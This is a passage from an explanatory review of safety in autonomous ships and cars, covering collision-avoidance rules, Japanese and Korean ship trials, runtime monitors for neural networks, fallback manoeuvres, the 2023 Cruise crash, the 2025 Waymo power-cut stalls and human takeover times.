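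*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* went further and used 18 standard encounters with two or three other ships, but it concentrated on cases where the trained ship has to give way. Such training gives a network little experience of the stand-on role, in which it must hold its course at first and then recognise if the other ship is not going to give way.

Developers can also search for such failures deliberately. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes traffic rules as formulas that a computer can check, looks for encounters in which the trained ship breaks them, and adds these encounters to the training. This finds weaknesses more efficiently than waiting for them to arise at random. However, it can find only breaches of rules written as formulas, and good seamanship is hard to express that way.

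Another difficulty is moving from the simulator to the water, which *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses for a real vessel in congested waters. A network may rely on the exact way the simulated hull turns, so developers often vary the simulated ship during training. For a large ship today, MPC has the practical advantage that engineers can inspect the predicted path and the score of each alternative. A sensible compromise is to let a learned network propose manoeuvres and have a simpler program reject those that come too close to other vessels.

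### Trials in Japan

MEGURI2040, a Japanese programme that the charity The Nippon Foundation launched in 2020, has run the most advanced trials on commercial routes. Six ships made demonstration voyages in early 2022. In the second stage, four ships with systems that can steer and avoid collisions passed government inspection and entered regular service, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

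| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger and car ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho, in the Seto Inland Sea | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops between | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ship for wheeled cargo, 11,413 | Hitachi to Kushiro | March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

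The routes cover varied conditions. The Seto Inland Sea has heavy traffic, islands and reefs, while the *Hokuren Maru No. 2* meets fishing boats and thick fog on its 1,600 km round trip. The *Genbu* was the only new ship, and according to The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026), it can also dock and undock automatically.

The programme's comparison of these ships to Level 4 cars gives a misleading impression of how they run. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) explains in *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025) that, for now, seafarers are always on board an autonomous ship to handle radio communication and watch for other vessels' lights and shapes. Without the lights and shapes, software may be unable to determine which vessels have priority under the COLREG. The programme's director, Satoru Kuwahara, says in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing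 World-leading Technologies* (2026) that the system's design lets people intervene when traffic is dense and the risk of collision is high, or when the system becomes less stable.

This is a reasonable way to start, but it limits how much the trials can show about collision avoidance. If the crew takes over in the hardest encounters, a safe voyage is evidence about the crew as well as the program. The August 2026 update from The Nippon Foundation (2026) confirms that all four ships are in commercial operation but does not state how often the crew intervened or how closely the ships passed other vessels. Those two figures, broken down by type of encounter, would be much more informative than the number of voyages.

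An autonomous navigation system can be useful even on a ship that still has a crew. Kuwahara gives the example of a coastal cargo ship that normally has six people on navigation watch, two at a time in three shifts. If the system replaced one person in each pair, three would be enough. The remaining officer in each shift would then be alone on the bridge, so the system's failures would matter more than they do today.

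### Avikus and longer voyages

Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, sells a system for larger ships on long voyages. In 2022, an earlier version steered the gas carrier *Prism Courage* for about half of a 20,000 km ocean crossing, while two classification societies monitored its performance. Popular Science's *A giant Hyundai cargo ship’s long haul in the Pacific* reports that the ship avoided about 100 potential collisions. That is about one for every 100 km under automatic control. An officer would have handled nearly all of these encounters with a routine change of course, so they should not be counted as 100 accidents prevented. Avikus did not specify where the system was active, which matters because open ocean is far easier to navigate than the approach to a port.

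Avikus's current product, HiNAS Control, detects other vessels, plans a manoeuvre and can carry it out. In 2026, after more than three years of joint work, the Norwegian classification society DNV gave it type approval, which allows Avikus to install the same design on many ships without repeating the verification. According to Avikus, DNV assessed the system's collision avoidance under the COLREG, as well as its alarms, displays and control of the ship. The company reports more than 500 orders, including a contract for 40 ships of the South Korean line HMM, which Avikus (2026) describes as the largest of its kind.

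These figures show that shipowners want the system, but not how well it performs among ships that break the rules. HiNAS Control is approved as a support system, so an officer remains on watch. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a modest next step, a study agreed in June of leaving the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty under specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. The partners plan to use data from real crews, including their response times, to decide where automatic operation should end.

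### When two rule-following programs conflict

Two ships' programs can both follow the rules and still risk a collision, because each uses its own numbers for the terms the rules leave open. In the crossing example, suppose the give-way ship slows from 15 to 10 knots, which would let the other pass 0.8 miles ahead. A change of speed takes time to show on radar, so the stand-on ship's program may classify the first ship as taking no action. Rule 17 then permits the stand-on ship to act, and it also slows to 10 knots. The ships are then on a collision course again, 18 minutes from impact instead of 12. Either ship could have prevented this by slowing down if the other had kept its speed.

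A similar conflict can arise when two ships' programs require different passing distances. Suppose the ships are 4 miles apart on opposite courses, each at 15 knots, and would pass starboard side to starboard side with 0.6 miles between them. One program requires a mile, so it treats the meeting as head-on and begins a turn of about 46° to starboard, across the other ship's path. The other program requires only half a mile, so it holds its course. When the first ship has turned roughly 17°, the two are on a collision course. The second program has to predict whether the turn will continue, and if it turns to port to restore the original passage, it cancels out the first ship's manoeuvre. Human officers have made this kind of mistake too. The liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket in 1956 after one turned to port and the other to starboard, each to widen the gap.

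Simulations can miss these conflicts if every ship runs the same software. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) considers crossing, overtaking and head-on meetings between two autonomous vessels that must both follow the COLREG. Two copies of one program use the same thresholds, so testing them against each other cannot reveal conflicts caused by different thresholds. Developers would need to test their programs against those of other manufacturers and against human officers.

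Ships could also broadcast their intended manoeuvres. AIS already broadcasts a ship's present course and speed, but not its next manoeuvre. If the give-way ship in the first example announced that it was slowing to pass astern, the stand-on ship would have no reason to slow as well. Sharing planned routes would also improve the closest-approach calculation, which otherwise assumes that a ship about to round a headland will continue in a straight line.

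Some of the necessary equipment is already being tested. NYK (2026) reports that in Singapore in May 2026, a ship sent its voyage plan to prototypes of the port's next traffic management system and received route information for pilotage from a support system ashore. A traffic centre could use this link between ship and shore to spot conflicting plans early. For two ships to agree on a manoeuvre directly, they would need more, including a common message format and a way to confirm that both have accepted the same plan.

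Ships that exchange intentions would still need the COLREG. Kayaks and many small boats would send nothing, and a message could be false or out of date. An officer can also make an agreement with the wrong ship, which is one reason British maritime authorities warn against relying on voice radio to avoid collisions. A program should therefore use a stated intention to improve its forecast of the other ship's movements, keep checking that forecast against radar, and be ready to manoeuvre under the COLREG if the ship does something else.

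## Recognising conditions the system was not trained for

A detector's measured accuracy applies only to conditions like those in its test set. Cars and ships therefore need a way to detect when conditions have changed or an output is doubtful for some other reason. The network's own confidence score often stays high when the network is wrong, so it is an unreliable check.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

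The last layer of a typical classifier computes a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which turns the scores into percentages. Raw scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car" give the pedestrian 97.6%. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 give the same 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The lower scores may mean that the object matches none of the classes well, but the percentages must add up to 100% even if the object is something else, such as a sofa.

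Training makes this worse because it keeps widening the gap between the network's score for the right class and its scores for the others, even on examples the network already classifies correctly. This pushes confidence towards 100%.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the objects it labels with 90% confidence are labelled correctly. Developers can check this on held-out images and reduce overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the 97.6% to 82%. But developers choose that number to suit familiar images, and it may be wrong in new conditions. Calibration also can't help with a pedestrian the detector misses entirely, because there is no box to score. *TRIM* (2026) calls such failures silent because the planner receives no sign that an object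 is missing.

### Ways to flag doubtful outputs

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. All of them process the same image, and the spread of their answers measures the uncertainty. If five networks put the chance that a roadside shape is a pedestrian at 90%, 20%, 70%, 10% and 60%, the disagreement is a warning. But networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so all five may miss the same person. Five networks also need about five times as much computing power as one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes ensembles and similar approximations as insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but useful for checking a model beforehand.

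A distance score compares the values a new image produces inside the network with those produced by the training images. Developers store the list of values for each training image. In operation, the monitor measures how far the new image's list is from the stored lists, for instance from the fifth nearest, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

An energy score uses the raw class scores s₁, s₂ and so on:

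E = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It is −5.0 for the first set of scores above and −1.0 for the second, and a higher value suggests an unfamiliar input. Both kinds of score can miss a new object whose shape or texture resembles a familiar one.

A monitor can also compare readings from different sensors. If a camera puts a car at 40 m and radar puts it at 55 m, with typical errors of 2 m and 1 m, their estimates should typically differ by √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 m. The actual difference of 15 m almost certainly means that one estimate is wrong or that the sensors have measured different objects, though it doesn't show which. The comparison fails when both sensors miss the same thing, as a camera and a lidar may in fog.

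The most direct check compares measured conditions, such as position, visibility or wave height, with the limits of the ODD and reports whether they are inside or outside. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules are easier to verify than a learned monitor. However, they miss any hazard that no rule covers. Wave height is usually reported as significant wave height, roughly the average of the highest third of waves, so individual waves can exceed 4 m when the reported figure is 2.5 m. The figure typically comes from about 20 minutes of data, so it also lags behind a sudden change.

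According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), the IMO's 2024 draft code for autonomous ships called for systems that can detect whether they are operating within their ODD. Tesla's warning system for poor visibility, which NHTSA is investigating, makes a similar check in cars. In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long after the view becomes obscured the system recognises the problem, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 m during each second of delay. NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe any conditions that obscure the view but that the system cannot recognise.

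### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A network can process an unfamiliar input correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is common in the training images because the developers chose poor training settings. A distance score may flag the Chinese sign and the rare European one, but it is unlikely to flag the common one.

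*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) ran a standard detector on 2,693 everyday photographs and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. The paper then tested how often various monitors ranked a random unsafe photograph as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and three monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, including a distance score, achieved only 52.5% to 54.3%.

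A monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures achieved 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network, and is trained so that the two match when the detector has found everyone. On unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as cartoons, sketches and bad-weather scenes, its average fell to 80.3%, compared with 68.9% for the best of the other three.

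With the monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. In bad-weather photographs, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting photographs of crowds, which are likely to include somebody the detector misses. The monitor also has to run the second network, which causes a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

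Tracking a detector's internal values over time can also help, because many failures develop gradually, for example as a parked van hides more and more of a pedestrian. *TRIM* applies this to lidar. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used single frames.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal approach. The second rejected images with extreme values for properties such as brightness and colour saturation. The third checked whether values in the network's final layers stayed within ranges recorded during correct detections. The network was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images under a strict standard that required an IoU of at least 0.7 for a correct detection.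 The percentages in the table are derived from the study's results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach limits (ODD) | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so the checks on approach limits and image properties did little better than chance. The network was right on 78% of the images outside the approach limits, almost as often as on the whole test set, so the ODD was a poor guide to where the network worked.

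When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog, the image-property monitor rejected 96% of the network's wrong outputs, but also 94% of its correct ones. It detected the fog regardless of whether the network could cope with it. The researchers accept such rejections in rare conditions, but conclude that current monitors reject too many correct outputs overall for safety-critical use.

### Why most alarms may be false

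Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for each correct one.

At a false alarm rate of 1% per scene, a car that meets a new scene every ten seconds will have a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A ship that meets one every five minutes will have a false alarm about every eight hours, but a person supervising ten such ships will get one about every 50 minutes, and nearly all the alarms that person gets will be false.

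To give one false alarm per true one, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one ordinary scene in 10,500. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scenes. If successive errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the ratio to about 1.1 false alarms per true one and still catch 90% of unfamiliar scenes, but successive errors usually aren't independent.

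The acceptable rate also depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Slowing down slightly every 17 minutes would be a nuisance, but stopping that often on a motorway would be dangerous.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction works with any network. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose a developer tests a network on 999 recordings in which the true distance to a pedestrian is known, and the 950th smallest error is 1.2 m. If the network later estimates a distance of 30 m, the method outputs a range of 28.8 to 31.2 m.

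If the new case comes from the same source as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the range contains the true distance. In general, with n recordings and an accepted error rate of α, the developer uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is then

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

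This probability is an average over cases like those in the recordings. Suppose 90% of the recordings are from daytime, when the range contains the true distance 99% of the time, and 10% are from night, when it contains it 59% of the time. The average is 95%. If the car then drives only at night, the range will be wrong in 41% of cases but no wider than before. The guarantee, like ordinary calibration, therefore weakens under the kind of shift that a monitor is supposed to detect.

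A developer can calibrate separately for night driving only with enough recordings made at night, and can't do so for conditions that nobody anticipated. Achieving very small error rates also takes a lot of data. For an α of one in 10,000, the method requires at least 9,999 recordings to give a finite range.

When classifying an object, the system outputs a set of possible classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and the software can treat a large set as a warning. But an unfamiliar object may still produce a small set that omits the correct class.

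### Simple components that limit learned ones

A simpler, verified component can also overrule the learned one. Hodge and colleagues describe such a design for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A program calculates all the states the vehicle could reach within a short time. If any of them is unsafe, the program hands control to a simple safety controller. Engineers must verify the switching program and the safety controller, but not the learned controller. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can serve as a similar check on following distance.

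The program must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. If a car at 50 km/h needs 21 m to stop and the program checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.4 m between checks, so the program must switch when an obstacle is still at least 22.4 m away. A larger problem is that the program, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, relies on perception to find the obstacles, and Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

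In aviation, researchers have found a way to correct every known error of a neural network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified versions of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system looks up its advice, such as "turn left", in a table with an answer for each combination of distance, bearing, heading and other values. Even a heavily reduced table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB. Neural networks can approximate the table in far less space, but they get some entries wrong.

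The researchers ran their networks on every entry and stored the correct answers for the ones they got wrong in a separate table. In operation, the software checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The networks alone were right on 99.65% of entries for turning and 97.77% for climbing or descending. With the corrections, both systems match the original advice at every entry and take up 4.8 MiB and 223 MiB respectively.

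The guarantee holds only at the entries. For values in between, the software uses the nearest entry, whose advice may not be the best. The full aircraft systems would also have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified ones.

This method can't be applied to a car's camera. It works for aircraft because a complete table of answers already exists and seven values describe an encounter. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them. The method could suit a ship's choice of manoeuvre, which depends on similar values to an aircraft's. But if encounters with one other ship needed a million table entries, encounters with two could need a trillion. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what the COLREGs leave open, such as how early to turn.

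Christensen, Tufte and colleagues limit a learned component at sea in another way, by restricting the actions it can choose. They use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, to recognise hazards by their meaning, such as a burning boat or a flag that warns of divers. When a fast monitor detects an unusual scene, the slower model either selects a path from a short list or keeps the vessel where it is. Other software has already checked that each path stays on open water, and an operator can override the model's choice at any time.

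In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model chose better than simple geometric rules did and kept the vessel further from fires. Models that responded in under ten seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones. A ship at 15 knots covers 77 m in ten seconds, which is often acceptable, but a car at 50 km/h covers 139 m. The safeguard is also weaker than it may seem, because the software that identifies open water is itself a neural network.

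### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how large perception errors can be before the controller becomes unsafe. Suppose a car needs an actual gap of at least 24 m to the car ahead, and its controller keeps the measured gap at 30 m or more. The car then stays safe as long as perception overestimates the gap by no more than 6 m.

Miao and colleagues define the contract as two requirements. The perception system's error must stay within a permitted limit under all the specified conditions, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe whenever the error is within that limit. Engineers can often prove the second requirement mathematically, because it concerns only the controller and the vehicle's motion. They have to test the first on data, because they have no exact description of how conditions such as fog change a network's output.

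In operation, the car has only the measured gap, so the correction that Miao and colleagues tested on camera-based cruise control uses the contract to calculate the smallest real gap consistent with that measurement. If the error is at most 6 m, a reading of 30 m means the real gap is at least 24 m, and the car acts as if it were 24 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the contract holds.

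With perfect perception, the simulated car completed every scenario safely, so the original failures came from perception. Nine of the 12 failures that remained after the correction occurred with one of the three steering methods and none with another, which suggests that how much error is tolerable depends heavily on the controller.

The same idea could work for ships. In the crossing example from the previous section, a 5° error in the other ship's course shifts the closest approach by almost 0.2 miles. A program that must keep a mile away could tolerate that error by aiming for 1.2 miles. It is harder to show that the error stays below 5° in rain, in heavy seas and for small boats. Miao and colleagues had a similar difficulty even in simulation, where the range their second model learned contained the true state in only 91.2% of test cases.

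## Fallback manoeuvres and human takeover

When a vehicle cannot continue normally because it has detected a fault or conditions it was not trained for, it enters a fallback state, a predefined condition with lower risk. For cars, the usual term is "minimal risk condition", which overstates the safety of that state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that some other action might be safer.

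### What a car can do

Slowing down is the mildest response. A car that needs 21 m to stop from 50 km/h needs only 9 m from 30 km/h, so a lower speed gives it time to check an uncertain detection again. Slowing down does not fix a lasting problem, such as a broken sensor.

Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes. The main danger is being hit from behind, because a human driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs almost 100 m to stop, even with hard braking. The stationary car may also block an ambulance.

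Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it requires the same perception and prediction that may have just failed, because the car has to find a free space, check for cyclists along the kerb and steer into the gap.

A car can also stop and ask a person for help. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m before the command arrives, not counting the person's reaction time. A slow answer to a stationary car only makes it wait, but wrong advice can still be dangerous, as when a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals.

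### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

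| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the car is accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the neighbouring lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The car's software stops tracking her, apart from brief intervals |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
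| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects wheel slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic might have been reasonable. An error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified them. The car stopped early only because her trapped body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

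Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and should not move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly. Waiting is risky too, because another driver could run into the stationary car. In this case the argument for waiting is much stronger, because the software had braked on the assumption that the unidentified obstacle could be a person.

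The human response was poor too. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. The remote staff described the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise's crisis team confirmed the dragging only at 3:45 the next morning. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later said that it had played, or tried to play, the full video to regulators without pointing out the dragging. It also said that the investigators had not established any intent to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

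### The San Francisco power cut

The Cruise car moved before anyone could advise it, but on 20 December 2025 many Waymo cars in San Francisco waited for advice that came too slowly. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer before moving.

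Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The system worked without notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total of 1,593 includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number caused by slow answers to requests.

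The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

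Suppose 800 cars share ten remote agents, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together the agents can handle 1,200 requests an hour, which is plenty when the cars need help at different times and each asks once every two hours. But if all the cars run into trouble during the same period, and each needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until each car waits about 30 minutes for an answer.

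Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because the surge came from a software rule about when cars should ask for help. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can tell the whole fleet about an outage so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its product director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

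This should help in another power cut, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause the cars to send different requests, or stop them from sending any. Some of the stalled cars also blocked each other, so an agent might have had to move them in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that this is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Waymo says it can add remote staff as demand rises, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to say how many it has per car.

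### Why a ship can't simply stop

A large ship may need 20 minutes to stop. Once stopped, it drifts, and its rudder can no longer steer it. A 2-knot current carries it almost 2 km in half an hour, which may be far enough to run it aground. A ship that stops in a busy channel also obstructs other traffic. Other crews cannot be expected to make special allowances for it, because the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

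The best fallback therefore depends on the ship and where it is:

| Fallback | Where it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position with thrusters | Sheltered water, on a vessel that can push itself in any direction | Loss of power or position data; a hazard approaching the vessel; most cargo ships lack the equipment |
| Anchor | Shallow water with room to swing | The anchor drags, or the ship reaches danger before it holds |
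| Continue slowly | Open water, or a channel where stopping is unsafe | Perception or collision avoidance is the part that failed |
| Hand over to a person | Anywhere with enough time and a working link, or a crew on board | The link fails, or the person understands the situation too late |

A small ferry can combine several fallbacks. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a simulated shore console for *milliAmpere2*, a Norwegian research ferry. The console has controls for holding position, dropping anchor and steering manually.

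Holding position is not always a good choice, even for a vessel that can do it. Christensen and colleagues, whose vision-language model selects from a short list of paths, had at least 11 people judge the options in each of 40 harbour scenes. They counted an option as acceptable if at least 60% of the judges approved. Holding position was acceptable in only 45% of the scenes, though it may do better after an ordinary sensor fault, since the scenes showed hazards such as a fire or a person in the water. The best model selected an acceptable action in 68% of the scenes, which is still too few to make it a dependable fallback.

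### Degraded state, fallback state, contingency plan

The IMO code arranges these responses in a sequence. If heavy rain makes a ship's cameras unusable, the camera system is outside its ODD, but the ship may still be able to navigate safely with radar at a lower speed. The code calls this a degraded state, as long as the ship as a whole remains within its operational envelope.

If the radar also fails, the ship leaves its operational envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position, and notify the crew and remote operators. The fallback must not create an intolerable risk, and its designers must be able to test it. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need several independent fallbacks available at once. If the thrusters fail too and the ship can't hold its position, it can no longer maintain the fallback state, and the crew or operators activate a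 contingency plan, such as anchoring or calling a tug. A ship outside its envelope that has not reached a fallback state may be in an "unsafe state", in the code's terms.

The code also requires that the responsible crew or remote operators "always be able and prepared to take over" from the automation. A human master must be responsible for the ship at all times, and may be ashore only if no one else is on board. The override must be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. Immediate control is of little use to someone who does not yet understand the situation, so the code also calls for "ample time and sufficient information", though it doesn't specify how many minutes are ample.

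Liam Talbot of IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, writes in its *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) that fallback may be the most complex part of the MASS Code. He asks how a ship can detect that it is approaching its limits, and what evidence would show that its fallback remains safe. The code leaves both questions to designers and regulators.

An operator can take over without steering the ship. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes passive monitoring, instructions to a whole fleet, short-term instructions to one ship's automation, and direct control. All except monitoring require a link that can carry commands to the ship. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways for the Dutch government and considers total loss of the data connection a critical risk. It concludes that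 a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a position or track.

### How long people need

Drivers usually take several seconds to resume control, and longer to drive well again. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 113 km/h. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the driver had been reading. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel about 800 m. There was no emergency, so some drivers may have taken their time. In an earlier simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

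A person can need minutes to take over control of a ship. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge, which resembles a takeover because the captain has to understand a situation that somebody else was handling. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, during which a ship at 15 knots covers 1.3 km. A few estimated that they needed up to ten minutes.

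In the most stressful cases, the captains recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes to act. They rated the watch officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 such cases, but found the bridge alarms effective in only 18. A captain who takes over from software would have only the alarms and displays. The sample is small and the figures rely on memory, and a remote operator already at a console would not have to walk to the bridge. Even so, the survey suggests that designers should plan for the slowest captains rather than the average one.

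*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator test of remote supervision by 32 gamers and navigators. Each participant intervened twice, once when the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and once when the participant had to notice the problem alone. Performance was worse when participants supervised three vessels instead of one, had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, or had no decision-support system. Neither group did better overall. Watching for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly encouraging, though a real watch lasts for hours and may pass without incident.

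Shipping companies hope to have one person supervise several ships, and Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers this likely on long ocean crossings. There is little evidence that it can work. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several ships in realistic conditions. A Leiden University thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, compared people who monitored one, three or six ships, but its 13 participants were too few to establish how many ships one person can safely monitor.

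The average workload is a poor guide here, as it was in San Francisco. Suppose an operator supervises ten ships, and each needs half an hour of help every 100 hours, at random times. While the operator is helping one ship, there is about a 4% chance that another will need help too. But if a storm or satellite jamming affects all ten, they may all need help at once. The IMO code partly addresses this by treating an abnormal situation that involves several ships as an alarm. It also requires that operators be able to pass a ship's alerts to a colleague, though this only helps if enough colleagues are on duty.

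### An empty bridge in the open ocean

In June 2026, Avikus and its partners agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for an ore carrier of the 325,000-tonne class, which spends much of its time in open ocean. In defined low-risk conditions, the concept would rely on crew who are on board but not watching. In all other conditions, the crew would run the bridge as usual. According to MarineLink, the ship's owner, Polaris Shipping, will supply data on crew response times. Avikus will define the navigation system's role, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will work out changes to the ship, and the classification society ABS will review safety and the regulations. They plan to publish the results.

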